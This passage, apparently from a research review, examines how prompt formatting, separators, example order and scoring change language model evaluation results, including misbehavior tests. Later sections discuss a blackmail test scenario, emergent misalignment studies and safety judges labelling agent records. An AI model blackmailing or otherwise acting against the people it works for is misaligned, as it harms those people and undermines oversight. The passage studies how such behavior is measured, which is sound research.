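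FormatSpread's wider search over 320 formats found larger differences. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. On the task with the 87.6-point spread, LLaMA-2-70B scored 92% in the best format and 4% in the worst. Random guessing would score about 50% because the task has only two options, so the model must have been systematically favoring the wrong option in the worst format. That looks more like the shifts toward one answer that Zhao and colleagues described than like a loss of ability. On another task, the same model scored about 48% in all 320 formats.

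A typical choice of format has a smaller effect than these extremes. When Sclar and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B on 500 formats per task, the median standard deviation was about 4 points. A researcher who picks a format at random will usually get a result within several points of the average, but occasionally one very far from it.

Sometimes one small edit was enough. The following pairs are among the more dramatic examples that Sclar and colleagues selected, all with log-likelihood scoring:

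| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after each double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Label two sentences [A] and [B] instead of [I] and [II] | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Write "comment" and "answer" in lower case instead of capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

Across all 53 tasks, 11% of random single edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points under log-likelihood scoring, compared with 24% under text matching. Part of the effect therefore seems to depend on how researchers score the answers, which is the basis of the main objection to this view. But large differences remain under log-likelihood scoring, which cannot miss an answer because of its wording. The scoring method can also change which format scores higher. In Sclar and colleagues' examples with text matching, the prompt with colons from the first row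 of the table scores 61.2%, and the one without them scores 33.2%.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compared the two scoring methods on eight newer open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. All eight models' scores varied more across formats when the models wrote out their answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points with log-likelihood scoring. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, with standard deviations of 5.5 and 3 points.

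Most of this evidence concerns answers that are either right or wrong. Sclar and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2-7B on 17 tasks that involved writing a sentence, such as the next line of a story, and scored each sentence's overlap with a reference text from 0 to 1. With five demonstrations, scores on a quarter of the tasks had a spread of about 0.1 or more across formats. Those scores are noisy, so it is hard to say how much the sentences' content changed.

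Format effects matter most when researchers compare models. Sclar and colleagues found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 0.141 probability that a different format would reverse the result by at least 2 points. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. Those significance tests, like the error bars on a misbehavior rate, do not account for changes in format.

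### Why no rule picks out the good formats

Sclar and colleagues tested whether some formatting choices, such as colons or dashes as separators, are consistently better than others. They ran LLaMA-2-7B with one demonstration on 31 tasks, using 500 formats per task. They grouped the formats by a single feature, such as the separator, and checked whether the middle half of the accuracies for one value lay entirely above the middle half for another. At least two separators differed this much on 43% of tasks, and at least two numbering styles did on 45%. The figure was 3% for casing and zero for the wrapper around a list number. Under a stricter test, which required almost the whole ranges to be separate, separators met the standard on 22% of tasks and casing on none.

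Changing the casing can still move accuracy by 10 points in a particular prompt, as the table of edits shows. The effect depends on the rest of the format, so capitals can raise accuracy with one separator and lower it with another.

Improving a format one edit at a time does not work well either. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and checked how often accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both. With three unrelated numbers, this would happen a third of the time, because two of their six possible orderings run steadily up or down. It happened 32.4% of the time on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others. Some of this could be noise, since each accuracy came from 250 questions and most single edits have small effects. Even so, an edit that helps gives little reason to expect another in the same direction to help.

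Good formats also carry over poorly between models. A format that beats another on LLaMA-2-7B also beats it on LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for Falcon-7B and its instruction-trained version is 61%. Lu and colleagues had found the same problem with example orders.

One plausible cause of the irregularity is the way models divide text into tokens. In many models, a word and the space before it form a single token. If a prompt ends with "Answer:", the model can continue with the token " Positive". If the prompt ends with "Answer: ", the space is already there, so the model has to continue with a different, less common token. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) gives this problem as a main reason for building models that read raw bytes instead of tokens. The same problem could explain why adding a space after a double colon had such a large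 effect, though Sclar and colleagues did not test this.

They did show that the format leaves a clear trace inside the model. For each prompt, they recorded LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before its first output token, reduced it to 100 numbers, and trained a classifier to predict which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on every task. Tasks on which two numbers were enough to tell the formats apart tended to have larger spreads, with a correlation of 0.42.

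### One character between the examples

A simpler experiment changes nothing inside the examples at all. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that stands between one demonstration and the next. They tried 30, including the line break, comma, exclamation mark and hash sign. All their models were post-trained, and the demonstrations and the question went into the user's message inside the usual chat template. The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and two smaller sets on science and common sense. These are the spreads in percentage points:

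| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

GPT-4o had the largest MMLU spread, 45.6 points, scoring 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". This figure should be read with caution, partly because OpenAI's interface did not give Su and colleagues the probabilities they needed. They scored GPT-4o on the text it wrote, whereas they apparently scored the open models by log-likelihood. They also had to write a new rule for finding the answer letter, because the standard one failed on GPT-4o's responses. The "?" result is also an outlier, since the next-lowest score was 48.9%, with the colon. Without "?", the spread would be 29.7 points.

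A single character can account for most of a spread in the open models too. Gemma's 16.4-point spread on CommonsenseQA comes almost entirely from "?", since the other 29 characters all scored between 79% and 81.4%. The separator directly follows the demonstrated answer in this setup, which would turn "B" into "B?", and a human might also read that as doubt. With most of the other characters, one example ends and the next begins on the same line with only that character between them, and few people would write a prompt that way. The experiment is stronger evidence that models are sensitive to unusual separators than that ordinary users will run into the problem.

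Su and colleagues write that one can put any model in the lead by changing the separator. Their detailed MMLU results support this if each model can use a different separator. Llama-3.1-8B with line breaks (52.0%) beats Qwen with "#" (41.5%) and Gemma with "?" (30.8%). When all three smaller models use the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators, Gemma leads with the other five (including the line break), and Llama never leads. Requiring a shared separator therefore limits how far someone can rig the ranking, but they can still choose one that puts either Qwen or Gemma first.

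There is a cheap partial remedy, which is to tell the model what the separator is. Su and colleagues added a line saying that the questions that followed were "separated by" the chosen character. Average accuracy rose for every model and test they tried, but their full results show that the spread did not always shrink:

| Model and test | Average accuracy without and with the line | Spread without and with the line |
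|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 49.7 → 63.9 | 23.5 → 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 39.8 → 42.7 | 18.3 → 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 73.7 → 76.5 | 16.1 → 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 29.9 → 57.8 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CommonsenseQA | 52.2 → 77.8 | 40.0 → 17.9 |

The rise in average accuracy suggests that the models had often failed to identify where one example ended and the next began. If so, unclear prompts explain part of the apparent sensitivity to punctuation, but the remaining spread needs another explanation.

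Su and colleagues also recommend the line break and the exclamation mark as generally good separators, but on GPT-4o the exclamation mark was the third-worst of the 30, and the line break was slightly below average.

One experiment tested what a separator changes inside a model by giving Llama-3.1-8B a list of key-value pairs and asking for the value of one key. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. A measure of how strongly the model attended to the right key was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. Demonstrations are useful because the model copies from earlier parts of the prompt, so a separator that weakens this attention could hurt many few-shot tasks at once.

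### Whether size and further training remove the effect

Su and colleagues compared two Llama models, one nearly nine times larger than the other. The larger 70B model had a slightly smaller spread on two tests and a much larger one on the third, which is more mixed than their conclusion that size does not make Llama more robust. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads at every size of LLaMA-2, with both one and five demonstrations, and in Falcon-7B after instruction training. So size and ordinary post-training do not reliably remove the effect, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

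Training models to be less sensitive to formatting has had limited success. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned each of their eight open models on examples in many formats and compared the results with ordinary two-example prompting on 52 tasks. Accuracy rose a lot, but the spread across formats fell significantly for only one model and rose for another. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with random separators and saw no consistent benefit. There was almost nothing to fix, because after normal fine-tuning the model's MMLU score varied by only 1.2 points across all 30 separators. It is unclear why this small model was so much steadier than the 8B one.

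Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, each written out with several templates. They tested the models on 11 datasets with unfamiliar tasks. Training on several templates usually worked better than training on one. For the smallest Llama, the score on the worst template rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the gap between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of performance. These templates also differ in wording, so the gap is not due to formatting alone.

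They also tested a method that penalizes a model for giving different answers to different versions of a prompt. On tasks like those in training, it made the Llama models' answers more consistent than any other method did, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. The models had apparently learned to be consistent on familiar material without learning to ignore format in general.

Corrections applied after training did better in Seleznyov and colleagues' comparison. The best was batch calibration, a relative of the "N/A" method from the previous section. It estimates the model's bias toward each label from a batch of $B$ real questions instead of an empty one, and subtracts it:

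$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x_i).$$

Batch calibration cut the spread significantly on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them. But it works by pushing the answers toward an even split. When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the tasks so that one answer was correct 90% of the time, its performance fell more than that of any other method. Like Lu and colleagues' entropy method, it is therefore a poor fit for tests in which misbehavior is rare.

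Another approach is to ask the same question in several formats and combine the results. Averaging the probabilities reduced the spread on four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could pull the average down. A majority vote avoids that problem and doesn't need access to probabilities. Seleznyov and colleagues used it on two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, and it reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases.

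### Evidence from larger and newer models

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were already much steadier before any voting. Seleznyov and colleagues tested them on 10 of the 52 tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |

This is the best evidence that stronger models are less sensitive to formatting. High accuracy, which leaves little room for scores to vary, cannot explain GPT-4.1's result, because its accuracy was close to Qwen's and its spread was about a sixth as large. The two large models still had spreads of up to 8 to 10 points on individual tasks. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarizes an older comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also found that more capable models were less sensitive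 to formatting but still affected by it.

These results are hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 45.6 points. Su and colleagues used more unusual separators and three times as many formats, and they had trouble extracting the answers. Any of these could explain much of the difference, and no one seems to have run both tests on the same model.

Both GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 date from early 2025, and tests that vary only the separators seem rare for 2026 frontier models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) comes closest to showing that the problem has gone away. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 97% to 99% of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, whether they received no special prompt, an expert persona or a fixed answer format. But such high accuracy left little room for a difference, and those prompts don't test punctuation or spacing.

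In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied separators, but only on Qwen3-8B. The model rated the sentiment of reviews and posts or flagged abusive ones. Replacing the colon after each field name with a space lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, and a tab lowered it by 4.4. Putting the fields on one line instead of separate lines lowered it by 7.9 points. The same edits also made the model more sensitive to the order of its demonstrations. Between a shuffled order and one that ran from the highest class to the lowest, the share of answers that changed was 11 to 16 points higher with the new separators than with the colon. Testing format and example order separately can therefore miss part of their combined effect.

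They also tested how changing the order of the labels, or the order and placement of the demonstrations, affected ten frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every test, every model changed between 8.5% and 61.5% of its answers. So the arrangement of a prompt can still change the answers of models from 2026, even if punctuation alone now has less effect. Researchers also still guard against format effects in open models. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), a November study of 29 models with up to 35 billion parameters, averages every result over 24 random templates.

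The large, steady models in these comparisons are all post-trained, and that training may explain some of their steadiness. Wang and colleagues' results for the two versions of Qwen3-8B suggest this, at least for the placement of demonstrations. The base model was 7.2 points more accurate than the instruction-trained one. But when they moved all or half of the demonstrations to after the question, the share of answers that changed was 20 to 26 points higher in the base model.

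## The view that much of the sensitivity comes from scoring and unclear prompts

Every accuracy figure in the last two sections depends on a rule that marks a model's output right or wrong, and that rule may score the same answer differently in different formats. There were signs of this in two earlier results. Sclar and colleagues found that small edits mattered more often under text matching than under log-likelihood scoring, and Su and colleagues had trouble extracting GPT-4o's answers in the test where it had such a large spread. Hua and colleagues go much further, arguing that modern models usually give the same answer in every format and that rigid scoring hides this.

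### How a right answer becomes a wrong one

Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the usual prompts to produce 12 templates for multiple-choice questions and 12 for each open-ended benchmark. They used all of the templates, so they did not select only dramatic cases. Eight of the multiple-choice templates label the options with letters, and four use numbers. Five of the 12 also tell the model how to phrase its reply, for example with "I have chosen option" followed by the choice.

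If the right answer is B, a model that follows this instruction will write "I have chosen option B", so it puts nearly all of its next-token probability on "I". Log-likelihood scoring, in its common single-token form, ignores "I" and compares the small probabilities left for A, B, C and D. Those may favor A for an unrelated reason, such as "A" being an ordinary English word. The model is then marked wrong even though it would have written the right answer. The same scoring may work well with another template that ends with "Response:", where a bare letter is a natural next token.

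Strict scoring rules for written answers have a similar weakness. Answers on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about novels and film scripts, are usually scored by their word overlap with a reference answer. If the model writes "Fifty years" and the reference is "50 years", the answer gets 0.5 out of 1.

The study covers seven post-trained models (four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and six benchmarks, three of them multiple-choice. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% in one template, the same as guessing among four options, to 90% in another, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the written answers instead, Gemma-2 averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The worst template had apparently made log-likelihood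 scoring inaccurate without affecting Gemma-2's knowledge of science.

Scoring also changed how well the templates agreed about which model was best. These are rank correlations between templates, averaged over all pairs:

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
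| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column gives the fair comparison. Adding three stronger models raises the correlation partly because they beat the smaller models in almost any template. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the four open models was still quite unstable when a judge scored the answers, though their scores may have been close together.

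Hua and colleagues found that newer models do not explain the stability, because Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation also fell, from 14.1 points to 1.8. The improvement also does not require a judge model. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that simplifies expressions and tests whether two of them are equal produced rankings as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both). Three students also graded 600 answers per benchmark, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed each model's average on ARC-Challenge by less than a point, but it cut the standard deviation of Gemini's own scores from 2.0 points to 0.5, so some of the remaining variation probably came from the first judge.

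Other researchers had already found the mismatch between probabilities and written answers. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) told post-trained models to reply with a single letter, then compared the most probable letter with the choice in the written reply. The two differed on 57% of questions for Gemma-7B, which tended to begin by repeating the word "Answer:", and on 10% for Mistral-7B. Written answers were more robust than letter probabilities to typos and reordered options, except in Mistral, where the two were about equally robust. *My Answer is C* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and adds that the mismatch is a particular problem on sensitive topics, where models often refuse to answer. Safety tests that only compare the probabilities of A and B cannot record those refusals.

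Seleznyov and colleagues found that written answers were less steady than answers scored by log-likelihood in all eight of their open models. Hua and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because their multiple-choice prompts contained no demonstrations, while Seleznyov and colleagues' ordinary prompts contained two. Demonstrations show the model that a bare label comes next, as log-likelihood scoring requires. How much a scoring method exaggerates sensitivity seems to depend on how well it fits the prompt.

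### Prompts that never state the task

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute much of the sensitivity to unclear prompts. Many sensitivity studies use very short prompts, in the style of the original GPT-3 paper, that don't state the task or the accepted answers. One such prompt gives a film review followed by "All in all, the film was". A reader might continue with "great" or "a mess", but the researcher compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative".

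Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts of this kind with ten full instructions for each task. A typical full instruction asks for the sentiment of a sentence, lists "negative; positive" as the options and tells the model to use nothing else. The researchers tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each in a base and a post-trained version. The tasks were sentiment, news topics, emotions and four sets of multiple-choice questions.

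On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points on average across minimal prompts, but by only 2 to 3 points across full instructions. Full instructions raised average accuracy by only about 3 points. With minimal prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the label words probabilities between about $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$. Which of two such small probabilities is larger can easily change with the wording. Across prompts, the average probability of the labels correlated with accuracy at 0.76 for this model, but at 0.34 for Llama 2 13B.

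The results for base models are more mixed. Full instructions did worse than minimal prompts on news topics in all the models, and on all three text classification tasks in two of them. Pecher and colleagues saw this mostly in the base versions, which are not trained to follow instructions. Two demonstrations per label were the most consistent remedy, and worked best in post-trained models. The usual way to make a prompt clear for a base model is therefore to add demonstrations, which again raises the question of how their order affects the output.

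Bad scoring and unclear prompts both make sensitivity look less like a defect, but in different ways. With bad scoring, the researcher misreads an answer that hasn't changed, whereas an unclear prompt can change what the model does. Pecher and colleagues trained a classifier to read the correct label from the model's internal state at each layer. On multiple-choice questions, the classifier was about 10% less accurate with minimal prompts and its accuracy varied more from prompt to prompt, and rescoring the final output would not fix either problem.

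The experiment by Pecher and colleagues also provides little evidence about punctuation, since they left changes to single characters for later work. Their minimal prompts for multiple-choice questions include "Everything points to" and one that stops after the options, and a human might not read these as the same request. Researchers also cannot always use the paper's remedy, a full instruction, when testing for misbehavior. In the blackmail scenario, a full instruction would list blackmail among the actions that Alex may take. That would suggest blackmail to the model, when the test is meant to show whether the model comes up with it unprompted.

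### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Even with good scoring, individual answers change with the template. Human graders checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 was right under every template or wrong under every template on only 52% of the questions. Random sampling cannot account for this, because the models always chose the most probable token. The share of stable questions was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 73% over all six benchmarks, and Hua and colleagues consider these rates high.

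That is reasonable for a benchmark score, because gains and losses on different questions largely cancel. GPQA is also very hard, and a model that is close to guessing will change its answer when the prompt changes slightly. But a model that misbehaves in 40% of runs of one scenario is similarly easy to shift, and a single scenario has no other questions to offset the change.

The study tested no base models and never varied example order by itself, and these are two of the cases that matter most here. It therefore cannot show that base models' answers are equally steady. Its MATH prompts contained demonstrations that changed along with the template, and accuracy stayed stable. But Chung and colleagues found a 7.7-point gap between two example orders for GPT-5.2 when it wrote out solutions to geometry problems, so scoring by letter probabilities cannot have caused the gap.

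Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes that don't show in the final answer. They split a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question and the options. In one example, the model must say which animal does not lay eggs, and changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template turns its answer from right to wrong. The combined contribution of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same.

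This is weaker evidence against Hua and colleagues than it may appear. The contributions add up to a score based on the probability of one answer token, a kind of measurement Hua and colleagues distrust, and large changes in the parts can cancel in the total. Qin and colleagues' comparison between models is more useful. Among the 50 open models they tested, base models were more sensitive than their post-trained versions. Hua and colleagues studied only post-trained models, so their finding of near-perfect stability may not extend to base models.

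### Judge models have prompts too

Rewording a judge model's own prompt can change its verdict. Hua and colleagues tried a second judge but did not test other wordings of the judge's instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) present *JudgeSense* partly as a reply, arguing that if judges are to remove the sensitivity from benchmarks, the sensitivity that judges add has to be measured too.

They gave 25 judges 880 items. Each item came with two instructions that ask for the same decision, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Judges sometimes disagree with themselves even when the prompt is identical, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated the prompts unchanged. They subtracted this ordinary disagreement from the disagreement between wordings, and set aside results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. The remainder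 is the agreement lost to rewording:

| What the judge decides | Agreement lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Which of two responses people preferred | 4.5 |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 3.4 |

Judges from the same company tend to share weaknesses, and once Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for this, only the first two losses were clearly above 2 points. Much of the large loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. Merging the ratings into "high" and "low" reduced that loss to 7.4 points. The researchers also withdrew an earlier version that had its own scoring artifact, in which one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers and made consistent judges appear to contradict themselves.

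Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it saw the correct answer and only had to check whether the response matched. But a reference answer does not remove the problem entirely. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate answers from four models against a reference on a five-point scale, using five wordings of the instructions. From one wording to another, 43% of the models' rank positions changed. The test used only 100 answers per model, so closely matched models could easily trade places. On yes-or-no tasks, the default wording's verdict matched the consensus of the five wordings 95% of the time.

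Judges of misbehavior work from a written policy, and *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether the policy's wording affects their verdicts. Four small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. The researchers rewrote the policy, for example by moving its exceptions to the front, and had three people confirm that the meaning was the same. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the judge did, and between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on unambiguous cases. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than on a rerun, so better judges may remove most of this problem.

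If the judge's instructions stay fixed, the same leniency or strictness applies to every response, which mostly raises or lowers all the rates together. The judge's sensitivity to its own instructions therefore does not by itself create differences between formats of the tested prompt. Scoring can distort a comparison of formats when the format also changes how the responses look. For example, a judge might give different verdicts on a threat in a server log and the same threat in a short story.

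### Letters, fixed replies and free text

The main difficulty with base models is that both obvious ways to measure misbehavior, reading written replies and ranking option probabilities, have problems. Wang, Hu and colleagues explain that researchers began ranking option probabilities partly because early models followed instructions too poorly for anyone to interpret their written replies. Base models still have this problem, but Hua and colleagues found the largest artifacts in option probabilities.

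The multiple-choice training that Tice and colleagues gave their base models should reduce these artifacts. Their comparisons between models are also more reliable than the individual rates. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI to the training text reduced the choice of misaligned actions from 45% to 9%, on the same questions and in the same eight formats. A scoring artifact is unlikely to explain a difference of that size. The 45% is less reliable as an estimate of how often the model would take misaligned actions if it weren't given a list to choose from.

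Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave more broadly, involves the same choice of measurements. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares the average log-probability per token of a fixed misaligned reply with that of a fixed aligned one. According to the paper, this comparison "does not directly estimate generated misalignment", because a model can come to favor one bad reply over one good reply while rarely writing either. The paper therefore also samples free responses, which a judge scores for alignment and coherence. A response counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence.

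*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses log-probabilities as its main measure because of doubts about the judge. The judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, so a rate based on a cutoff of 30 mostly counted how often it gave one particular score. Hua and colleagues made the opposite switch, from probabilities to a judge, for a similar reason, to get a steadier measurement.

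The coherence cutoff matters especially for base models, which often drift into another topic or start a new document. Suppose that a base model writes 100 responses in each of two formats:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent responses | 90 | 45 |
| Coherent and misaligned responses | 18 | 9 |
| Misbehavior rate over all responses | 18% | 9% |
| Misbehavior rate over coherent responses | 20% | 20% |

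The usual misbehavior rate is twice as high in format A as in format B, but only because format B produces more incoherent responses. Among coherent responses, the model is equally likely to misbehave in either format. Reporting both rates would show this, but it requires judging coherence reliably, and *JudgeSense* found that judges were most sensitive to wording when rating coherence. Those judges were rating summaries, and the effect on rambling base-model text could be larger or smaller.

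### An experiment to separate the explanations

One could test the competing explanations by measuring the same behavior in several ways across the same formats. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) provides some of the tools. Its benchmark can score free responses, compare the probabilities of two lettered options, or compare the probabilities of complete aligned and misaligned replies, although the paper itself uses only free responses. A suitable experiment would take a base model and its post-trained version, write one scenario in perhaps 20 equivalent formats, and then do the following:

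1. Sample 200 free responses in each format.
2. Copy the responses into one common layout before grading, so that the judge cannot react to the format.
3. Have the judge grade misbehavior and coherence separately, with two wordings of its instructions, and have people grade a subset.
4. Measure the probabilities of lettered options and complete replies in the same formats, and record how much probability the letters receive in total.
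5. Repeat everything with an added opening paragraph that says what kind of document this is and whose action comes next.

If scoring is the main cause, rates measured from the lettered options will vary widely across formats while the human grades barely change, and the two will disagree most where the model gives the letters little probability. If unclear prompts are the main cause, the human grades will also vary across formats, but adding the paragraph will make them more similar. Differences that remain after the paragraph is added, even when only coherent responses are counted, would be real changes in what the model does.

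The comparison has to allow for sampling noise. Even if the true rate were 20% in every format, the rates measured from 200 samples per format would vary across formats with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The added paragraph also needs care, because a base model processes it as part of the document, and it may change the kind of text the model predicts next.

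## The view that a base model has reason to treat formats differently

A base model uses a document's layout, including its colons and blank lines, to predict what comes next. Blocks of "From:" and "Date:" lines are common in email archives, where most messages are routine. A name in capitals above a line of speech is common in screenplays, where a character who finds a compromising email will probably use it. If the blackmail scenario looks like a screenplay, a high blackmail rate may be an accurate prediction of how the text continues. On this view, two formats that are equivalent to a person who wants an answer can still be different evidence about what comes next, so different misbehavior rates need not be errors.

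The same reasoning applies to the author of a text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that a speaker's values and style persist across documents, so inferring who is speaking can make the text easier to predict.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested a cue that directly names a document's source, its web address. The researchers trained one base model with an address at the top of each document for the first 90% of training, and another without addresses. They then sampled 4,096 texts from each model, with and without Wikipedia's address in front, and scored them with a toxicity classifier. The address lowered the average toxicity of both models' output. The effect was larger in the model trained with addresses, but ordinary training text was apparently enough to teach the other model some link between source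 and tone. A dash is a weaker cue than an address because it gives at most a hint of the source.

### An average over document types

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, provide the mathematics. They suppose that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs what tends to follow what. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that has learned the training text perfectly then predicts

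$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

This is an average of the predictions that each concept would give, weighted by how probable the concept is in light of the prompt. If the concepts are document types $d$ and the scenario's content stays fixed, the misbehavior rate in format $f$ is

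$$r(f) = \sum_d P(d \mid f)\, r_d ,$$

where $r_d$ is the rate for documents of type $d$. Suppose there are only two types, thrillers with a rate of 40% and company records with a rate of 2%:

| Layout | Weight on thriller | Weight on record | Predicted misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenplay style | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21% |
| Email headers | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8% |

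The rate falls from 21% to 5.8% although the model's expectations about thrillers and about company records have not changed. This requires the change of layout to shift the odds of a thriller from 1:1 to 1:9, a factor of nine in favor of company records. A switch from screenplay style to email headers could easily do that. A switch from colons to dashes probably could not, because both marks appear in every kind of document. The account therefore predicts large effects from layouts that belong to a recognizable genre and small effects from punctuation. It also implies that no layout in this example can push the rate below 2% or above 40%.

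Xie and colleagues proved a narrower result. As demonstrations accumulate, the weight settles on the concept that generated them, provided that each demonstration reveals enough about that concept. The proof assumes that no separator is much more likely under one concept than another, which rules out most of the evidence that a layout could provide. A poor separator could still do harm, because the information in each demonstration has to exceed an error term that includes $2\log(c_2/c_1)$, where $c_1$ is a lower limit on the separator's probability under the right concept and $c_2$ is an upper limit under the wrong ones. This part of the error is zero when $c_1$ and $c_2$ are equal and about 2.2 when $c_2$ is three times $c_1$.

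### Whether order effects fit the theory

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents from five concepts, with about 10 million tokens. Small models trained on it learned to use demonstrations, but models trained on a single concept or on random sequences of tokens did not. The researchers then tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four demonstrations. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same set.

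So large order effects can appear without human language or post-training. It is less clear that they reflect correct prediction. The researchers generated the demonstrations in each set independently from one concept, so their order held no information about the task. The model tested was also the smallest of its type. With 64 demonstrations, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 85% for a larger one, so poor inference probably explains part of the effect.

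A more general objection is that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors. If the order of some examples carries no information, an exact Bayesian predictor must ignore it, but language models' predictions still depend on it. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested a related requirement, that a model's forecasts should not drift on average as outcomes sampled from the model are added to the sequence. The forecasts did drift over long sequences, and the paper concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

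Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that the useful question is how much the violations worsen predictions. They gave post-trained Qwen2.5 models 256 outcomes from a random source and compared the next prediction with the ideal Bayesian one. For a source with two possible outcomes, the 7B model's predictions were 0.020 bits worse than the ideal and the 14B model's were 0.011 bits worse, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. A model can therefore predict almost as well as an ideal Bayesian even if the order of the outcomes affects its predictions.

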